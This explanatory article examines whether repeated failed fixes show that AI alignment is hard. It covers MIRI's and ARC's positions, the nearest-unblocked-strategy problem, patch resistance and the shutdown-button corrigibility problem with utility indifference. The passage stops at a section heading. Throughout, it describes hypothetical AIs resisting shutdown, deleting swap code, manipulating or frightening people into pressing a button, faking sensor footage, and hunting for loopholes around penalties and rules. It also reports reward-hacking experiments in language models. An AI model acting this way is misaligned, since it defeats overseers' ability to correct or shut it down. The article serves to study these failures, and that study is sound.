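# Repeated failure to find fixes as evidence that AI alignment is hard

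## What the dispute is about

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the objectives their developers intend. In much of the early work, researchers imagined a system far more capable than any they could build, looked for a way it could go wrong, and asked what change to the design would prevent that. Some of the people who have done this longest found that the changes kept failing, and they take the failures as evidence that the problem is hard. Others think the same failures are very weak evidence.

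In a typical exchange, a theorist describes an AI with the goal of making people happy and points out that a capable enough version would start giving them heroin. A colleague proposes that the AI lose 100 points whenever it gives anyone heroin. The theorist answers that it will use cocaine instead. The colleague extends the penalty to every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and the theorist says the AI will research a new one. The colleague then forbids the AI to force any psychoactive drug on anybody, and the theorist says it will build a separate machine to do so. If the ban covers all machines, the theorist continues, the AI will pay humans to do it. If the ban also covers everyone who might drug people against their will, the AI will plan an advertising campaign that gets people to take heroin voluntarily.

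These steps come from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in alignment theory. In the entry's sixth round, the programmers also penalise persuasion, and this seems to end the trouble. The AI goes back to telling jokes and taking out the garbage. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

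The theorist concludes that something about the goal makes this kind of fix fail, and that a sixtieth would do no better than the sixth. The colleague concludes that the theorist is good at thinking of objections, since the theorist both invented the AI's moves and decided whether they worked. In a comment under the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offers another reading. He treats the story as an argument specifically against giving an AI an explicit, directly defined goal, and expects reasonable people to be working on other designs anyway.

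### Who is arguing

The main proponent of the theorist's position is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such an AI with human values would be a serious problem, and the institute changed course. From 2013 to 2018, it worked on mathematical foundations and ran workshops for researchers from various backgrounds. By 2020, according to MIRI's own history, its leaders doubted that this research would produce useful results in time. The institute now spends most of its effort on outreach to the public and governments, and it wants AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem.

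In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a large online supplement. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces parts of the supplement, also quotes an earlier draft of it, in which Yudkowsky and Soares called the technical intuitions gained from years of failed fixes "the real reason for our particularly strong confidence in this problem being hard". The post says this sentence should have been in the book itself.

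Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit that has searched for solutions on paper. Its current research looks for formal explanations of how neural networks behave. ARC says it is unsatisfied with any algorithm if it can see a plausible way the algorithm would eventually fail. This lets it reject most ideas without building them, but it may miss some that would work on realistic models. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for outside ideas on how to get an AI to report honestly what it knows, states that ARC could describe a case where each training strategy tried so far fails, though such cases may or may not come up in practice.

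Christiano nevertheless rejects MIRI's inference. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that MIRI's failed search for a formula "is not much evidence" that the thing it was looking for is unworkable. People on both sides accept that failing to find something can be informative, but they disagree about how informative MIRI's search was. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, writes of one part of the centre's present agenda that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

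Critics who favour experiments are a looser group with no institute of their own. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview summary by the research group AI Impacts, mentions a common view in machine learning that researchers will solve problems as they come up. Christiano does not go that far, but he expects to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error on real systems. One reader of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay defending the paper method, objected more sharply that the method makes researchers plan around one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. The reader's example was an AI that gets a reward for approaching diamonds and might come to value either diamonds or the reward process. A theorist may assume the worst and drop simple reward training altogether, even though the outcome depends on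 details of training that somebody could measure.

### The vocabulary

For AI that far surpasses humans in every capacity, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) defines alignment as the technical problems in "robustly directing superintelligent AIs at intended objectives". ARC aims to train models to be helpful and honest. Neither goal requires perfection. Yudkowsky has set a very low standard, a powerful AI that carries out an enormous engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he maintains that developers are not on course to meet it.

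A failure mode is a way an AI system could come to act against its developers' intentions, like the heroin plan above. A fix, or patch, is a change to the AI's design, goal or training meant to remove one failure mode. Theorists call a difficulty patch-resistant if simple fixes only move it somewhere else. Arbital's entry *patch resistant* traces most alleged cases to two causes. Sometimes the bad behaviour, such as staying switched on, helps with almost any goal, so an AI blocked from one way of doing it will take the next best way, which is liable to look very similar. In other cases, what the developers want is too complicated for any simple description to capture, and each new description has its own bizarre optimum. The happiness story is mostly of this second kind.

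Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its developers correct, modify or shut it down. MIRI introduced the term in 2014. The property matters because nobody expects to get an AI's goals right at the first attempt, so developers need to be able to change them later. An AI that competently pursues its current goal has a reason to prevent this, because that goal will probably go unfulfilled if it is replaced. MIRI's best-known series of failed fixes, about an AI with a shutdown button, is an attempt to remove that reason.

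In a paper search, a builder proposes a design and a breaker looks for a failure story, meaning a plausible account of how the design would end in serious misalignment. ARC used a dialogue between two such characters in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" of the prizes), and the names have remained in use. In practice, one person often plays both roles. In an example from Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), the builder proposes an AI that predicts what its cameras would record if it followed a given plan, and that chooses plans whose predicted videos look good to human judges. The breaker replies that the AI may understand the world better than the judges do. It could then find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows pleasant fake footage, which would score higher than footage of any real future.

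Christiano thought this sort of thing was pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and he still rejected the design. Under his worst-case standard, one plausible failure story is enough to reject a design, however improbable the story. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that the game can also be played less strictly: the builder may argue only that a design will probably be safe, and may answer a far-fetched story by giving reasons to think it improbable. Some of the criticism discussed later applies to the worst-case standard but not to more lenient versions of the game.

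### What "hard" can mean

"Hard" can mean at least four different things here, and how strong each side's arguments look depends on which meaning the reader has in mind.

MIRI does not make the strongest claim, that alignment is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin*, a long 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. To illustrate how a simple solution can take a very long time to find, he cites the mathematical function that each unit in a neural network applies to its input. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, which is complicated and fragile. The ReLU works much better, and it is just max(x, 0), which keeps a positive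 number and turns anything else into zero.

A much weaker claim is that the effort spent so far has not solved the problem. Hardly anybody disputes this, and both sides think the effort was small. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book concedes that MIRI's workshops did not explore every possibility and that the world has worked far harder on string theory. Christiano agrees that the effort was small but draws the opposite lesson, that at present we mostly don't know how hard alignment is.

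Another claim is that researchers are unlikely to solve the problem in the time available. This is MIRI's main claim, and it depends on both how hard the problem is and how much time remains. Yudkowsky adds that the first attempt with a dangerously capable system has to succeed, because a failure kills everyone. Someone could accept all of this and still think the technical problem is fairly ordinary, as Soares does. In a 2022 post, he calls it "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from thinking alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He describes it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, which humanity has done many times, though somewhat trickier than usual because people must master it before they have had much time to work with the systems. He is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on the parts he considers central.

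Finally, "hard" can mean patch-resistant, which means that piecemeal fixes keep failing. Such a problem could still be solved quickly once somebody has the right idea. Arbital's entry on the term gives an example from the history of AI. Both burglars and earthquakes can set off a burglar alarm, so if the alarm goes off, news of an earthquake should make a burglary seem less likely. Researchers who represented everything in formal logic could not capture this reasoning compactly and kept adding special cases. Causal models later handled it easily.

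Repeated failure to find fixes is most directly evidence that the problem resists simple patches. Concluding that "we won't solve this in time" requires further premises about how much effort will go into the problem and how much time is left. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of skipping this step by generalising from pessimism about solving problems easily to pessimism about solving them at all. The vagueness of the word "hard" makes this shift easy to miss, and it also affects whether MIRI's own statements are consistent. The draft sentence about the "real reason" for confidence is compatible with Soares's 2022 denial if the failed fixes revealed resistance to simple patches, but not if they revealed extraordinary technical difficulty.

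### The two arguments

The theorists argue that able people have proposed many fixes for a few central failure modes, and that every fix failed because the same difficulty turned up in a new place. If working fixes were common and easy to find, somebody would probably have found one. The theorists conclude that working fixes are probably rare, and that developers should not count on finding one quickly.

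The critics answer that researchers reject a fix as soon as anyone can tell a plausible story in which it fails, and that someone can always tell such a story about a sufficiently powerful imaginary AI. Researchers would therefore have rejected every fix even if several would have worked in practice, so their failure to find one doesn't show whether the problem is hard.

### What an empty search is worth

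The disagreement has the same form as asking how sure someone should be that their keys are somewhere else after they look in a kitchen drawer and don't find them.

When someone searches a drawer for their keys and finds nothing, how much they learn about whether the keys are there depends on how they searched. Suppose they emptied the drawer onto the table, a search that would miss keys in the drawer only one time in twenty. If the keys are elsewhere, the search is certain to find nothing, so finding nothing is twenty times as probable if the keys are elsewhere as if they are in the drawer. This number is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Now suppose they opened the drawer only an inch, in the dark, and would have missed the keys nine times in ten. The ratio falls to about 1.1, and they learn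 almost nothing. If they were bound to miss the keys, the ratio is exactly one, and they learn nothing however many times they repeat the search.

Researchers can miss a working fix in two ways. They can stop searching too early, which is roughly Christiano's point about how little work anyone has done. They can also find a fix that would work and reject it because it might fail, which is the charge against the worst-case standard. More searching would not correct this second error.

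The search for alignment fixes differs from a search for keys in a drawer in that the keys may not be there at all, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that alignment has a solution. The dispute is over whether working fixes are plentiful or scarce, and a search could easily find none in either case.

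## The argument that failed fixes reveal difficulty

Failing to find a working fix does not by itself show whether working fixes are scarce, so the theorists need more than the fact that MIRI's fixes failed. The draft sentence from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites the "technical intuitions we gained from this process", meaning MIRI's attempt to design an AI that accepts correction. On the most favourable reading, the theorists came to understand why the fixes kept failing.

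One reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* complained that nobody should rely on intuitions they can't spell out when human extinction is at stake. The post's author replied that experts have such intuitions all the time, and that the sentence about MIRI's intuitions was meant to explain its confidence, not to make others share it. An outsider assessing the argument therefore has to look at the reasons MIRI has managed to put in writing, many of which are on Arbital.

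### Patch resistance

Patch resistance can come from behaviour that helps with nearly any goal, or from aims too complicated to describe simply. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives an example of each.

Staying switched on helps an AI achieve nearly any goal, so theorists call it a convergent instrumental strategy. If programmers penalise an AI for deleting its shutdown code, it may write a routine that restarts it afterwards. If they penalise that too, it may build a second agent to continue its work while it is technically off. Each penalty blocks one way of continuing but doesn't remove the AI's reason to continue.

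To see the trouble with complicated aims, suppose developers build an AI to make people smile, since smiling usually goes with happiness. The AI proposes to fix people's lips in place with metal pins. The developers redefine the goal as the brain states that normally produce smiles, and the AI proposes the same heroin and opiates as in the happiness story. When they explain that happiness should come from what happens in people's lives, it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world.

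Arbital's explanation is that human values have high algorithmic complexity, meaning that even their shortest exact description would be very long. A simple substitute can agree with them in everyday cases, but the situation that scores highest on the substitute will almost certainly not be one that people would rate highly. This complexity is easy to miss because a single word can name a complicated category. An exact boundary around every molecule that the word "poisonous" covers, for example, would be enormously complicated.

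These two sources need different remedies. An AI that accepted shutdown could still drug people before anyone shut it down. Even if an AI's picture of human values were nearly correct, it could still have a reason to stop people from correcting the remaining errors.

Arbital contrasts human values with abilities that have a common core. A system that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture without help could probably work out Gödel's theorem too, without anyone programming in each result separately. Human values seem to lack such a core, so correcting one mistake about them does little to correct the next. Arbital therefore describes the central project of alignment as a search for safety properties that have a common core.

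### The nearest unblocked strategy

The story of the AI that moves from heroin to cocaine to advertising illustrates what Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose the AI scores plans by how much happiness they would produce, and gives heroin 95, cocaine 94 and telling jokes 20. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −5, so the AI switches to cocaine instead of the jokes the programmers hoped for. Cocaine scores well for the same reason heroin did, so the new plan closely resembles the one they penalized.

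More generally, the AI begins with a utility function U1, a rule for scoring outcomes, and chooses the best plan it can find, X1. The programmers dislike X1 and add a penalty P1, so the AI now maximises U2 = U1 + P1. For a while, its best plan looks fine. Then it becomes more capable and can think of more plans. One of these, X2, scores highest on U2 and differs from X1 only about enough to avoid the penalty.

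Programmers who test the AI during the quiet period will conclude that the penalty worked. Arbital therefore predicts that anything developers patch until it works at one level of capability will break at a much higher level.

Arbital gives three preconditions for an endless series of patches. First, the AI must be searching for plans that meet some criterion, so that it still applies that criterion after programmers block a plan. Second, there must be too many possible plans for the programmers to check all those similar to the blocked one. In noughts and crosses, they could forbid the centre square and be sure they had missed nothing, because they can examine the whole game. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of success. Chess is far too large to check, but winning is exactly defined, so the programmers of a chess program don't have to keep patching it.

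In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a program called Eurisko in a naval wargame. The rules required every fleet to keep some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules to make the swap slower. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the rest of the fleet agile. Getting around a fix in this way requires a search, a rich set of options and a rule that misses the rule-makers' intention, but it doesn't require anything close to a superintelligence, since Eurisko was primitive by present standards.

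### The premises

With the mechanism in place, the theorists' argument needs four premises:

1. Able people tried a varied set of fixes and meant them to work.
2. The fixes failed for a shared reason.
3. That reason lies in goal-directed planning, and would remain if researchers replaced their simplified model with a better one.
4. Real AI systems add complications to the model and remove none of its difficulties.

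If all four hold, simple fixes to real systems will probably fail too.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the fixes failed for a shared reason. Someone who has tried ten keys in a lock knows little about the eleventh if each key failed for a different reason, such as being bent or being made for a bicycle lock. If they look into the keyhole and find it full of glue, they know that removing the glue would help, and they can be almost certain that the eleventh key will fail if the glue stays. They could have been just as certain after the second key if they had looked then.

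A theorist who knows why earlier fixes failed can judge an untried one by checking whether it leaves the cause in place. If ten fixes failed for unrelated reasons, the theorist can only make a rough guess from the track record. But a prediction based on a shared cause is no better than the diagnosis, and it doesn't apply to fixes that remove the cause. Ten failures with a shared cause also count as fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence.

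### Whether the fixes were varied and serious

MIRI's researchers clearly meant their fixes to work. According to *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they anticipated the first fixes developers would try once AIs began to resist changes to their goals, worked out how those would fail, and looked for something deeper. They brought mathematicians to their workshops, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea.

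It is less clear that the fixes were varied. Most of MIRI's published attempts adjust the goals of an agent that maximises an expected score, and critics have attacked this restriction. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, has since proposed a rather different fix, which is to make corrigibility the AI's only goal so that it has no other goal to protect from correction. By October 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours podcast, essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice.

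When the failed fixes are similar to one another, a shared reason for their failure is also weaker evidence that the problem is hard. Ten variations on one design will tend to fail for the same reason whether or not other designs would work.

### Whether they failed for one reason

The diagnosis is fairly well supported in the happiness story, because after every penalty the AI still looks for whatever scores highest on a faulty description of happiness. Even Christiano agrees that this approach "looks totally doomed".

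In the exchange under Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky suggested that his real disagreement with Christiano might be about whether advanced AIs will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano had in mind AIs that do what their overseers would approve of. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that these would also turn out to be maximisers once somebody worked out the design in more detail. If he is right, the cause of the earlier failures is also present in designs that seem to lack it. But the failed penalties give his forecast little support, because it is about a different design.

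A diagnosis can also be so broad that it explains nothing. "The AI found a way round it" describes almost any failure of any fix, so it doesn't help anyone tell a good fix from a bad one. Arbital's three preconditions are better because they imply that removing any one of them should stop the trouble. But they don't cover everything MIRI has found. The supplement describes some designs in which the AI prevents people from pressing the shutdown button and others in which it tries to get them to press it. A theorist can trace both to an AI that prefers one outcome to the other, but that is a different diagnosis from the complexity of human happiness.

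A commenter on Arbital sees the recurring obstacle as a normal stage of theoretical research. When people first attack a hard problem, they often find many promising approaches, each with at least one part that doesn't work. They can't get past this obstacle until they understand it, but then they can look directly for a solution, and the rest is often easy. On this view, a shared obstacle is good evidence that the next routine attempt will fail, but weak evidence of how long the problem will last.

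Some support for the claim that alignment techniques share failures comes from outside MIRI. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether developers could make AI safe by combining several imperfect techniques. This works well only if the techniques fail in different circumstances, since ten techniques that always fail together protect no better than one.

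Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. For each pair, they judged whether there was a non-negligible chance of failure. An AI might pretend to be aligned from early in its training, for example, or several AIs might collude. Capabilities might grow too far or too suddenly, and judging an AI's work might be about as hard as doing it. Narrow training on something like insecure code might make a model misbehave much more widely, or an AI might apply what it learned in alignment training to new situations in a dangerous way. Finally, developers might be unwilling or unable to pay for a safe but expensive technique.

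| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may come to outperform its supervisor | 6 |
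| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 |

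The three techniques that are easiest to fit into current practice (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all their weaknesses. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. This supports the idea that fixes that look different can fail for the same reason.

Dung and Mai's analysis is weaker evidence than MIRI's argument needs. They chose general failure conditions and left out those specific to one technique, which accounts for some of the overlap they found. They also judged what might happen without running experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their table lists iterated amplification as not subject to deception or collusion, which contradicts their discussion.

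Dung and Mai trace much of the overlap among the three cheap techniques to a shared training process, in which a model first learns to predict a huge amount of text and developers then adjust its behaviour. This cause is different from goal-directed planning, and another kind of training might avoid it. Dung and Mai also find that debate and representation engineering have largely complementary weaknesses. According to their table, combining the two would leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered, if anyone can make them work together.

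### Whether the reason belongs to planning itself

MIRI ties the failures to planning by arguing that, to solve hard problems, a capable AI has to find strategies that nobody foresaw and get around obstacles instead of giving up. A developer's safeguard can be one of those obstacles, and the thinking that gets around the others will tend to get around it too. MIRI therefore calls corrigibility "anti-natural". Its researchers add that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people correct it, a simple version should have turned up in their toy models.

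Some mathematical results suggest that the problem extends beyond MIRI's original model. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing, and if it prefers the other outcome, it will press the button itself. The theorem covers some agents that do not maximise an expected score, but it requires several conditions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it does not mind tampering with the button as such. A designer might hope to escape the theorem by building an agent that does mind tampering.

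Other results don't establish that a system that avoids shutdown would do great harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a proof by Turner and colleagues that optimal policies in certain decision problems tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown closes off all other options. Turner and colleagues then conjecture that such policies would gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't argue for this at length.

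Thorstad objects that an AI may have many goals. Staying switched on might help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so predicting the AI's choice requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them. An existential catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an AI might have. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it predicts, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the ones MIRI worries about most.

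Experiments with language models show that the nearest unblocked strategy problem, at least, does not depend on an idealised agent. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave a model simulated regulations and rewarded it for strategies that scored well under them. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a rule against it and continued training. The new rules kept pushing the model towards subtler loopholes, and the process never stabilised.

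In 32 of the simulations, Liu and colleagues used real regulations with the later amendments removed. The trained model found loopholes matching 61 percent of these amendments. When they showed the same model the growing list of rules without training it further, it matched 43 percent. Continued optimisation seems to drive the search for loopholes, as Arbital's account would predict. But the experiment also encouraged this search by rewarding strategies most when they beat the best score so far.

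*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes similar failures to using a capable model to optimise a stand-in for the real objective, whatever the training choices. But it identifies a different immediate cause from Arbital's. The model starts out competent enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before it has discovered the safe one, so it explores too little. An AI that explores too little and one that keeps finding new loopholes may both exploit a bad objective, but they don't obviously need the same fix.

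### Whether real systems only make things harder

MIRI compares its toy problems to textbook exercises about a perfect sphere rolling down a smooth slope. A student who can't solve those will have even more trouble with a real ball on a real hill. The supplement page *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* makes the general point that "all the extra complications in the real world don't make the problem easier."

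Fixes can fail in a theoretical model because the model leaves out something that would make them work in practice. A theorist who studied walking on a frictionless floor, for example, would find that every gait fails. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* gives an example from machine learning. The VC dimension, a classical measure of how flexible a model is, seemed to imply that large neural networks would fit their training examples too closely and then fail on new ones. In practice, large networks often do well on new examples because of something about real networks that the theory left out.

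The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested that an AI might learn a general rule from a series of patches. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid breaking blue vases, then red ones, and eventually black ones with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong proposes giving the robot the whole list and having it work out what the rules have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first rule requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong hopes that a rich enough set of examples could teach an AI prohibitions that nobody had written down, such as one against imprisoning small children.

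This challenges the assumption that every fix has to be a narrow ban. Arbital concedes that a single instruction to avoid low-value plans would be enough if an AI fully grasped what people value, but doubts that any set of examples people could supply would convey so much. Whether examples could do so depends partly on how well learning systems generalise, which researchers can test on real systems but not on an imaginary maximiser.

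Armstrong's proposal also has a weakness that more examples may not fix. The robot might instead infer from the list that its owners add a rule whenever they notice something broken, and learn to hide the pieces. Even a robot that understood why its owners made the rules would still need a reason to care, and if the rules obstructed an AI's goal, understanding them better could help it evade them.

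## A worked case: attempts to make an AI accept a shutdown button

The fixes that MIRI has documented best are for an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should work normally until somebody presses the button and then shut down, and in the meantime it should leave people free to press it or not. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this aim into five requirements. (The colleagues were Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong.)

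1. The AI shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent a press.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get anybody else to press it.
4. Any AI it builds, and any later version of itself, also obeys the button.
5. Otherwise it does its normal work as well as it can.

A weak AI can easily meet all five because it can't do anything about the button. They become hard to meet once an AI can consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building helpers that have no button. Soares and colleagues chose shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction, and so a small model of the whole problem. They did not expect anyone to fit literal buttons to such systems.

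The fixes below use two scoring rules. U1 scores normal work and U2 scores shutting down safely. They are unrelated to the U1 and U2 of the happiness story. Suppose the AI expects 10 points on U1 if it keeps working and 3 points on U2 if it shuts down. Its developers have a 50 percent chance of pressing the button. The AI can lower that chance to 10 percent by giving up one point's worth of work to obstruct them.

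### Swapping the goals

The obvious program maximises U1 until somebody presses the button and U2 from then on. Before the press, the AI judges every plan by U1, including plans about the button. Shutting down gets no work done, so say it scores 0 on U1. If the AI leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If it obstructs the press, it expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it obstructs. The 3 points for shutting down under U2 make no difference, because the AI isn't using U2 yet.

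*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes another way for this to go wrong. Because the swap is bad for U1, an AI that can edit its own program will delete the lines that perform it, and pressing the button will then have no effect.

### One score for both cases

A more experienced programmer would give the AI a single score, V, from the beginning. V equals U1 if nobody presses the button and U2 if somebody does. This solves part of the problem. The AI now keeps the swap code, because pursuing U1 after a press would score badly on V. For the same reason, it builds helpers that follow V too.

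But the AI can now compare the two cases. If p is the chance of a press, it expects

V = 10(1 − p) + 3p = 10 − 7p,

which rises as p falls. Leaving the button alone is worth 6.5 points, and obstructing it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4.

Now suppose a setback cuts the value of the AI's continued work from 10 to 2. Its expected score becomes 2(1 − p) + 3p = 2 + p, which rises with p, so the AI has an incentive to get the button pressed. If it can't reach the button, it can frighten someone else into pressing it.

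Soares and colleagues proved more generally that an AI will give up some of its score to prevent a press if the score for shutting down is too low, and to cause a press if that score is too high. With the numbers from before the setback, obstruction is worthwhile when shutting down scores less than 7.75. A trick that raises the chance of a press to 90 percent, for the same loss of score, is worthwhile when shutting down scores more than 10.25. Between those values, the AI leaves the button alone.

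That range depends on how many points the AI loses by using each trick. If it loses a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. The balance must therefore be more exact as the AI gets better at manipulating people, and if it loses no points for manipulation, only a score of exactly 10 works.

### Balancing the scores once

The programmer can create that balance by adding 7 to every U2 score. The AI still prefers the same way of shutting down, and both cases are now worth 10. Obstruction would lower the AI's expected score to 9.1, so it leaves the button alone.

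After the setback, work is worth 2 again but shutting down is still worth 10, so the AI's expected score is 2 + 8p. Under the unbalanced V, making a press certain instead of impossible gained the AI one point. Now it gains eight, so the balancing has made this failure worse. If the AI instead wins a lottery and work becomes worth 20, it has the opposite incentive and goes back to trying to prevent a press.

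### Utility indifference

The next step is to redo the balancing every time the AI's prospects change. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed something like this for an AI whose guard has a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, but an AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to.

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea. In their version, the AI takes an action a, learns whether anybody has pressed the button, and acts again. Its score is

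- U1, if nobody presses the button;
- U2 + f(a), if somebody does;

where f(a) = E[U1 | no press, a] − E[U2 | press, a].

E[U1 | no press, a] is the average U1 score the AI expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button, and the other term works the same way for U2. At the start, f is 10 − 3 = 7. If the AI chooses its next action after the setback, f is 2 − 3 = −1. The AI's expected score is always the same whether or not someone presses the button.

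Soares and colleagues proved that this makes the AI pursue U2 after a press, because f is settled by then and adds the same amount to every way of shutting down. They also proved that the AI won't give up any U1 score just to change the chance of a press. Before a press, it behaves exactly like a U1-maximiser that is certain nobody will ever press the button.

That false certainty causes trouble when the setback is still in the future. Suppose there is an even chance of a setback tomorrow, and the developers' decision to press the button doesn't depend on it. Without interfering, the AI expects an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points if nobody presses the button. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever there is a setback, the button will stay unpressed only when there is no setback, so that average rises to 10. The compensation then raises the average for when the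 button is pressed to 10 as well. The AI would therefore give up almost four points of work to build the arm, even though the arm does nothing to prevent setbacks.

Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. In their example, a coin is worth 10 points on heads and nothing on tails, and the arm raises the AI's expected score from 5 to 10. More dangerously, an AI that can't reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that its programmers press the button. If the programmers tend to shut the AI down after what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change the programmers.

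Indifference also loses the one clear advantage of V. Say the AI is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would lower its work score by 0.01. If they don't obey it, a shutdown will be a disaster that scores −1,000 on U2. An AI that maximised plain V would write the extra code. For the indifferent AI, the compensation grows to cover the disaster: 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010. Leaving the code out is therefore worth 10 whether or not anybody presses the button, while writing it is worth 9.99. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the gain from leaving the code out and however large the disaster. Armstrong's original version avoids this failure, but it still makes the AI act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

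### What the 2015 paper left open

Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of U1 and U2 would meet all five requirements, but they did not prove that the shutdown problem has no solution. They considered managing the news the easier of the two failures to fix. It might go away if the AI evaluated what its actions would cause, instead of averaging over the cases in which nobody presses the button. The other failure, neglected machinery, looked harder to them because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

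They also doubted that their list was clear enough. The fourth requirement asks the AI to keep its helpers obedient, and the fifth asks it to work as well as it can, but the list doesn't specify how much performance the AI should sacrifice for obedience. "As much as it takes" is a bad answer because the AI might use all its resources to check and recheck that it can shut down. They also didn't know how to write U2. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping all its machines at once, but if it dismantled the building first, parts of the AI would have to keep running for days. They suggested that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation altogether.

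The paper also dismisses, more briefly, the idea of adding penalties for deception, because the AI would still search for exotic ways to influence its programmers that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

They also rejected making the AI uncertain about its goal, but other researchers have developed that idea further. In the Off-Switch Game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, an AI tries to do what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is, so it treats a press of the button as evidence about what the human wants. The AI may have thought that carrying on was worth 10 to the human, but if somebody who knows better reaches for the button, it concludes that carrying on is worth less than 3 and stops.

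This fix works only for mistakes the AI knows it might be making. Soares and colleagues imagined an AI that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. It would be willing to learn which, but would still resist anyone who wanted it to stop drugging people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which programmers' errors in setting up the reward remove the AI's reason to obey.

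### The workshops

MIRI took the button problem to the workshops described earlier, where nobody found a really good idea. Its account presents the fixes as a conversation with a computer scientist, who responds to the failure of rescaling with "some other clever idea" that turns out to be equivalent to the AI believing the button can't be pressed. The account doesn't identify this idea or list the others that participants tried, so outsiders can check only the failures of the fixes described above.

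MIRI's researchers now wish they had called the shutdown problem the preference-learning problem. The button stands for any yes-or-no answer from people that an AI might use to adjust its preferences. They wanted an AI that would accept such answers without removing the mechanism for receiving them or manipulating people into giving convenient ones. It also shouldn't work out in advance where all the answers will lead and then ignore people who protest that they made a mistake.

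MIRI also learned from the workshops how hard the problem was to explain. Grantmakers and journal editors saw the simple puzzles and assumed MIRI expected real AI to be simple and mathematical.

### Theorems about a wider class of agents

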